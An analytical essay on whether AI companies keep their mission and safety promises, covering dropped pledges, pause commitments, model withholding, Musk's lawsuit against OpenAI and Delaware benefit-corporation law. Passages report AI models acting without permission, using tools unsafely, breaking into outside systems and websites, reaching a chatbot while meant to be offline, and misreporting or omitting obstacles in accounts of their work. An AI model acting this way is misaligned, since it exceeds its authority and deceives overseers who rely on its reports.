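On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue from its AI principles. The new principles refer more generally to international law and human rights. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika of Google, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. They may sincerely believe this, as many people outside the company do. But the change also gave Google access to a growing market, and an ordinary corporation can rewrite its principles without anyone else's consent.

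The pledge began with pressure from employees, and that pressure may have weakened. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that companies often respond to criticism because they fear losing staff, so he wants more employees to object loudly and, if necessary, resign. Google's record fits this argument, though the military's interest in AI had also grown a great deal since 2018.

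The same change happened elsewhere, including under a different legal structure. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta moved away from bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. But Anthropic kept two limits, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost its Defense Department contract over them. This is the strongest counterexample to Lévesque's conclusion, because the company gave up revenue and exposed itself to government retaliation. The decision may have attracted some customers and recruits, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on them to make up for a conflict with its own government.

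Even a promise that a company pays to keep can be hard to verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, reporters pressed Dario Amodei about a strike in the Iran war that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

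### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

Elon Musk's xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023, a month after it was founded. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". In May 2024 it ended that status without announcing it. The Future of Life Institute records that xAI continued to describe itself as a benefit corporation in its lawsuit against OpenAI until at least May 2025. The change became public in August 2025.

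xAI announced $6 billion in new funding in the same month that it dropped the status, but there is no public evidence that investors asked for the change. Nor was the status expensive to keep, since Nevada mainly asks a benefit corporation to publish a yearly report on the good it has done. Profit is therefore a weaker explanation here than indifference. Musk and his fellow shareholders could end the commitment by themselves, and the public learned of it more than a year later.

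### Promises to pause

A promise to stop development is one of the most expensive an AI company can make. In 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more powerful than its safeguards could handle, and to wait until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic retreated from that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, published in 2026, and the Future of Life Institute has urged the company to restore it.

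Anthropic weakened its most expensive promise even though it had a Long-Term Benefit Trust to guard its mission. Under the earlier policy, the board had to approve any changes in consultation with the trust. The trustees may have objected in private, or they may have agreed that the old promise was unwise.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework now lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These limits are useful, but the provision still lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards.

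Companies have a reasonable defence for weakening a promise to pause. A developer that pauses alone may only fall behind its rivals, and a modest promise it will keep is worth more than a stronger one it would break under pressure. But both arguments were available in 2023, when Anthropic made its original promise. The difference by 2026 was that the models were much closer to the point at which the company might have had to pause.

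The companies have replaced some of these promises with conditional ones. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. The institute points out that each statement depended on several leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms outsiders could verify. Such a promise costs a company nothing until those conditions are met, and no single company can meet them.

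Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the index's reviewers, says companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates the change at OpenAI, whose framework still requires safeguards, but he is right that the companies have backed away from a firmer commitment.

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it before it comes due, so counting broken promises would make the industry look more reliable than it is. OpenAI has also changed its mission statement. According to Bizz Buzz's *From nonprofit idealism to corporate power*, the tax form it filed in late 2025 no longer mentioned safety or being "unconstrained" by the need to make money for investors. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* treats this as an explicit sign that profit now comes first. That reads too much into a change of wording,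 since OpenAI had just agreed with two attorneys general that its directors would consider only the mission on questions of safety. Still, the new statement gives critics fewer commitments to hold the company to.

Companies can also try to shape the laws that would replace their promises. Wiblin describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that he says Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved the case and persuaded a court in Washington that the danger was imminent. The order would expire after 45 days. States would lose their power to stop a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has good reason to want courts to check officials, given its treatment by the Defense Department. But Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause by itself, and its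 proposal would make it hard for anyone else to impose a pause.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

The best-known case of restraint is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Mythos to the public, although no law required the company to hold it back. The model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

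The restriction cost Anthropic some sales, but not for long. In June the company released Fable 5, a related model with added safeguards, though the Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $3.7 billion a month. If selling Mythos to everyone would have raised that by 10% for two months, the company gave up:

10% × $3.7 billion × 2 = $740 million

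The 10% is only a guess, and the true figure could be much lower if Anthropic did not have enough computers to serve many more customers.

Anthropic's executives appear to have made the decision themselves, and there is no sign that the trust had to force them. They also had selfish reasons to be careful. If criminals had used Mythos to shut down banks or hospitals, Anthropic could have faced ruinous lawsuits and much harsher treatment from the government. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for its maker. Chosen organisations could still use the model, and this arrangement has lasted. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and again reserved the stronger Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

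So a company that cared only about profit might have done the same. But such a company might also have taken the risk, since Anthropic couldn't rule out a rival selling a similar model first. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic takes large, sudden dangers seriously, but weaker evidence that it would make a sacrifice when the harm fell only on other people.

OpenAI soon did something similar. It delayed GPT-6 Astra for extra safety testing after finding that the model might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks under OpenAI's own framework. When it launched the model on 3 September, it limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. Each of the two leading companies loses fewer customers by holding back the most dangerous abilities when the other does the same.

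### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal called this a rare case of a major AI company cancelling a release over safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). The model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help, but in tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done.

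Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*, 2026). Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and getting it to persist when a task gets hard. The news reports do not identify who made the decision. It could have been Altman or the nonprofit's safety committee, since either can stop a release, so the case can't show whether OpenAI's unusual structure made a difference.

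Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI less than it might seem. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and expected to reuse the cancelled model's base for later versions, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next model, on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have launched in October, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade.

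OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. Businesses don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of its work. The company was under unusual scrutiny too. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it apologised for its response to an incident in which its models had entered Australian government websites, and the UK's AI Security Institute published findings that GPT-6 Astra launched simulated cyberattacks more often than earlier models. Rai (2026) noted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Altman had called for slower AI development earlier that month. Releasing a less trustworthy model would have made him look insincere.

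The next model, GPT-6.2, raises some doubt about how firm OpenAI's standard was. Its system card says it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it followed human intentions, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes this passage and adds that similar scores from a more capable model suggest OpenAI is losing ground. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because its reports were misleading. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than the cancelled model in this respect and still slightly worse than GPT-6, so OpenAI did not necessarily lower its standard. But it did not require every new model to be at least as honest as the last one it released.

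OpenAI's interruptions to training are better evidence that it will accept a cost. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It held back one large training run until 28 August while it set stricter security requirements. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most powerful models until it had added more protection.

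OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. Some of the interrupted training was for GPT-6 Astra, which it released to customers in September, and it had a strong interest in keeping its agents from breaking into other companies. Even so, OpenAI interrupted important work more than once without waiting for its rivals, and it still released one of the world's strongest models in November. This weakens the claim that no company can stop alone without falling behind, though a pause of several months would be a much harder test.

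In each of these cases of restraint, the danger could have hurt the company as well as the public, and tests or monitors had revealed it quickly. If a warm chatbot slowly caused its users to lose their friends, no test or monitor would detect the harm, and the chatbot might earn more each year. A company would therefore find a promise to withdraw it harder to keep than any promise Anthropic or OpenAI kept in 2026.

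## Can courts and attorneys general enforce a public mission?

If a company refuses to withdraw a chatbot that makes people lonelier, someone else has to make it keep its promise. Courts and state attorneys general are the obvious candidates, because a company can't simply ignore a court order. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the closest any court has come to judging whether a frontier AI company abandoned its mission.

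### What Musk accused OpenAI of

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for its offices. He first sued in February 2024, and that August he filed the federal case that went to trial. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust exists when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Musk said he had made his gifts on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). He also claimed that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust.

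Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed and OpenAI's for-profit business dismantled. OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, or about $3,500 for every dollar he gave.

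Musk's best evidence dated from 2017, and FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* quotes much of it. That September, he told his co-founders to commit to the nonprofit or lose his funding, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. In November, Brockman wrote in his private journal that if they became a "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and then moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. Musk's lawyer compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

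OpenAI's lawyers argued that the gifts came with no conditions and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company, as long as he controlled it. In 2017 he had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". Altman sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. Harvard law professor John Coates testified that the for-profit arm had created around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported.

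### Why the judge let a donor sue

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court ruled in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians* that a charity's trustees could sue too, partly because leaving all enforcement to one official was difficult in practice. The court still wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public. In 2005 a California court extended the right to sue to a donor who had paid for a professorship at UCLA and objected that the university had not hired anyone qualified to fill it.

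Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers relied on these cases when she let Musk's claim go to trial in January 2026. She ruled that a donor has a special interest in how a charity uses the gift, and that Musk kept this interest even though he donated through intermediaries. She was less sure that his gifts had created a trust. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that in March 2025 she called that question "a toss-up" and refused to stop OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. But she said that if a trust existed, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", according to Fortune (2025).

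Her ruling on standing could help other people who have donated to an AI nonprofit, but it doesn't help the rest of the public. For example, someone whose friend has withdrawn into conversations with ChatGPT has no donor's claim against OpenAI if she never donated to it. Anthropic's early backers have no such claim either, because they bought shares instead of making gifts.

### A verdict about timing

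After a three-week trial, a nine-member jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit for his main claim was three years, so he could not rely on harm from before August 2021. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that timing was the first question on the verdict form, so the jurors did not need to answer the rest.

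Musk had argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 on terms that he said removed OpenAI's profit caps. Microsoft's right to profits from that investment began at $60 billion and was due to grow by 20% a year from 2025. After ten increases it would have reached:

$60 billion × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ $370 billion

A limit that grows so fast hardly restrains anyone, so Musk's argument had some merit. But the jury found that he knew as early as 2021 about the conduct he complained of (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). In September 2020 he had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which made it hard for him to claim he learned of the problem later.

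The case therefore did not decide whether OpenAI broke a promise. Even if Musk had won completely, the mission would have remained largely untested, because his two terms concerned OpenAI's legal form and its openness. A court could have enforced both without considering whether ChatGPT benefits humanity. Openness might even make the world more dangerous if it meant releasing powerful models to everyone.

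Time limits on lawsuits are a poor fit for a mission that a company abandons gradually, though there are good reasons to have them, since memories fade and companies need to know when old decisions are safe from challenge. A court may tell someone who sues after the first small step that nothing has gone wrong yet, and someone who waits until the change is obvious may miss the deadline. Outsiders also lack the evidence they need to sue early. Musk, for example, got Brockman's journal only because he had already sued.

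Musk promised to appeal, but Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested he might have difficulty winning. Appeals courts usually defer to findings of fact, and she had treated when Musk knew as a question of fact. The jury's role was advisory, so an appeals court would review the judge's findings. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), the law professor Shari Diamond said that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court.

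Musk also cannot appeal until the judge permits it or the rest of the case ends, because his claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition are undecided. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment that he could appeal at once. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account based on court records, reports that by mid-August she had not granted it and he had not filed an appeal. It also reports that a mediator was trying to settle the whole dispute. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* describes an appeal by Musk's company xAI in a separate lawsuit over trade secrets.

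### What "Not for Private Gain" achieved

Attorneys general have broader powers than donors do. They can investigate a charity, ask a court to remove its directors, and recover money it has misused. They act for the public, so they don't have to show that they gave the charity anything or lost anything themselves.

In April 2025 the public letter *Not for Private Gain* urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to use these powers against OpenAI's first restructuring plan. Page Hedley, the former OpenAI employee, was the lead author, and the signatories included AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates. The letter warned that the plan would eliminate "most, if not all," of the safeguards OpenAI had called important to its charitable purpose, as Weiss reports.

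OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control. Both officials were already reviewing the plan and Musk's lawsuit was under way, so the letter was at most part of the reason. But the campaign gave the officials detailed legal arguments and evidence that prominent people cared about the result. By October the officials had secured the nonprofit's power over the board, the rule that safety decisions be based only on the mission, and regular reports to their offices.

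They did not save the profit caps. Whether that hurt the nonprofit depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. The cap in the 2019 structure was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would receive a share of the returns only after investors and employees had reached it. Suppose the cap was exactly $250 billion and the nonprofit would get everything above it. If OpenAI eventually paid out $200 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, whereas its present 26% stake would bring it $52 billion. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the caps would have given it $750 billion and the stake gives it $260 billion. The two arrangements are equal when the total payout is:

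$250 billion ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ $338 billion

Later investments had their own caps, so the true figure was probably higher. The charity now does better if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if OpenAI makes the extraordinary profits that the caps were designed for.

### What the attorneys general can do now

The two attorneys general had the most influence before the restructuring, when OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not sue. Now that the deal is complete, they would have to sue to enforce a condition the company resisted.

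Some conditions would be easy to enforce. A judge can quickly establish whether OpenAI gave 21 days' notice of a change to the nonprofit's rights. The mission-only rule would be much harder to enforce. If the directors released a risky model and said they had believed it was safe, an attorney general would have to prove that revenue influenced them. The best evidence would be in private messages and the directors' memories.

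Limited staff and information also constrain attorneys general. Tallarita thinks they are "too busy and understaffed" to police nonprofits. The meetings required by the settlement save them some investigative work, but the attorneys general have no inspector of their own inside OpenAI and depend largely on what the company tells them at those meetings.

There is no public sign that either office has gone to court over the conditions. OpenAI may have complied, or officials may have settled problems privately or missed them. OpenAI appears to have met the one-year deadline for appointing directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board, which suggests that a precise condition with a date can work without a lawsuit.

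### The first Delaware ruling on what PBC directors owe

Anthropic has never been a charity, so enforcement of its mission depends mainly on the law of public benefit corporations (PBCs). For thirteen years, almost no case law explained how that law worked. CNA reports that in 2017 the online marketplace Etsy gave this uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a PBC. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the first Delaware decision on the duties of a PBC's directors came on 29 July 2026.

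The case concerned MPower, which lends to international students. Its loan agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it was running short. Two investment funds that already held nearly $109 million of its debt and a quarter of its shares offered new money if they could convert the debt into shares. The price was eventually $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 at the last funding round in 2021. The deal would give the funds about 85% of the company and reduce everyone else's stake from 74.5% to 15%.

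A committee of three independent directors approved the deal in March 2025, although owners of more than half the shares had written to object and ask for a vote. Some of the other shareholders sued, saying the committee had not searched hard enough for a better offer.

When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the best price reasonably available. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) decided that directors of a PBC have no such duty, because the statute tells them to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. He did not need to decide whether a court should still check that the balance was reasonable, because the statute protects directors whose decision is informed, free of conflicts and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. He treated the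 last condition as a test for waste, which usually means the company got nothing in return.

The decision protects directors who favor a mission. Suppose one bidder offers $100 billion for an AI company and plans to close its safety team, while another offers $90 billion and would keep the team. An ordinary company's board would normally have to accept the higher bid, but the board of a public benefit corporation can accept the lower one.

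But the board could also take the $100 billion and say it had weighed everything. A shareholder who sued on behalf of the mission would face the same tests as MPower's investors, and a sale for $100 billion is clearly not waste.

MPower's directors did not have to show that they had weighed the students' interests. The shareholders argued that the directors had not balanced the competing interests, but they did so only in a later brief and without supporting facts. Cook said they could have asked for the company's internal records first. The shareholders had also complained only about price, one of the three interests a PBC's directors must consider. By the same reasoning, a shareholder who complained only that the board had ignored the public might lose too.

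Campaigners could still make some use of the ruling. Directors have to inform themselves about all three interests, so internal records showing that a board never discussed how the company's product affects the public could support a claim. The board could defeat that claim by commissioning and reading a study of those effects, even if it then changed nothing.

### When a mission statement misleads investors

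A stock market listing such as Anthropic's creates another way to take a company to court. Investors can sue under federal securities law if a company misleads them about something important and they lose money when the truth comes out. If the false statement is in the prospectus for new shares, they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. These suits become more likely after a listing because the company has many more investors and a public share price makes their losses easier to calculate. OpenAI would face the same risk if it listed.

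A statement such as "we work for the benefit of humanity" would probably be too vague to support a lawsuit. Shareholders sued Goldman Sachs in 2010 over statements including "Our clients' interests always come first", and in 2023 an appeals court stopped them from suing as a class. A specific statement is riskier for a company. If an AI company told investors that it tested every model for a certain danger before release, and internal records showed that it had skipped the test, the investors would have a much better case.

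But securities law protects investors' money, and a company can profit from violating its mission. If a company secretly made its chatbot clingier and earned more as a result, the share price might rise and investors would have no loss to claim. They could sue only if the secret came out and the price fell, and any compensation would go to them, not to the lonely users. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission can act without showing that investors lost money, but it still has to show that the company made a misleading statement. Companies can reduce their legal risk by making fewer or vaguer promises, which would make their missions even harder to enforce.

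### Proposals to widen enforcement

Tallarita proposes giving outsiders both the power to enforce a mission and a strong incentive to do so. He quotes James Madison's principle that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Company lawyers already create such incentives for investors, and he wants AI companies to try the same for safety. He admits the problem may have no solution.

Legislators could start by giving affected groups standing to sue. A consumer organisation or mental health charity might sue on behalf of people whom a chatbot had made lonelier, even if none of them had lost enough to sue alone. This would address the biggest gap in PBC law, which is that the intended beneficiaries of a mission have no claim. It would work best for specific promises, because a judge would otherwise still have to decide how much loneliness is too much. The time limit for suing would also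 need to change, perhaps to start when the company publishes the relevant information.

If a public official enforced the mission, the law would not have to specify which groups may sue. Delaware could give its attorney general the same authority over the missions of large PBCs that she has over charities. Since 2005, Britain has had a regulator for community interest companies, which are similar to PBCs, and it can investigate them and replace their directors. An office that supervised a trillion-dollar AI company would need technical staff and a secure budget, or it would have the same weakness Tallarita sees in charity regulation. Delaware also earns a large part of its revenue from companies that choose to incorporate there, so it has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

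Required audits and published benefit reports would be cheaper and would make every other kind of enforcement easier. If Delaware required public benefit corporations to publish an audited report every year, instead of sending shareholders a statement every two years, campaigners would learn of problems while there was still time to sue. A false report could also expose the company to claims from investors and state consumer protection officials. An honest report that showed growing loneliness would not create liability by itself, but the directors could no longer say they didn't know about it.

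### The risk of opportunistic suits

Wider standing would also attract people who want to hurt a company or make money from it. OpenAI's lawyer called Musk's case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The jury didn't rule on Musk's motives, but there are reasons to suspect them. He started xAI before he sued, and he wanted the court to remove a rival's chief executive. Three months after his first lawsuit, xAI quietly gave up its own status as a benefit corporation.

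Even a weak case can be expensive when the sums are this large. If Musk had only a 2% chance of winning the $134 billion his expert calculated, OpenAI and Microsoft's expected loss would have been:

2% × $134 billion = $2.68 billion

A company in that position might pay a great deal to settle a claim it would almost certainly win. It might also avoid making any promise that a rival could later use against it.

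Still, a selfish claimant can be useful, much as Madison wanted rival ambitions in government to check each other. Few people who cared only about the mission could have paid for three weeks of trial against OpenAI and Microsoft, and the public learned about Brockman's journal because a competitor had the money and motive to sue.

Limiting what claimants can win would discourage some abuse, but Musk's case shows that it isn't enough. The money would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit, yet he could still have gained from the damage to a competitor. Screening claims would help more. California already lets its attorney general authorise a private person to sue over a charity's assets, and a legislature could extend this to the missions of PBCs. The attorney general could then reject a rival's weak case and approve a consumer group's strong one, and the claimant would pay for the lawyers.

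A legislature could also restrict these suits to duties that a judge can check, such as publishing an audit or completing a promised study. A court could then order a company to measure how its chatbot affects friendships and publish the results, without deciding whether the company had benefited humanity. Such an order would benefit the chatbot's users considerably but would be of little use to a competitor.
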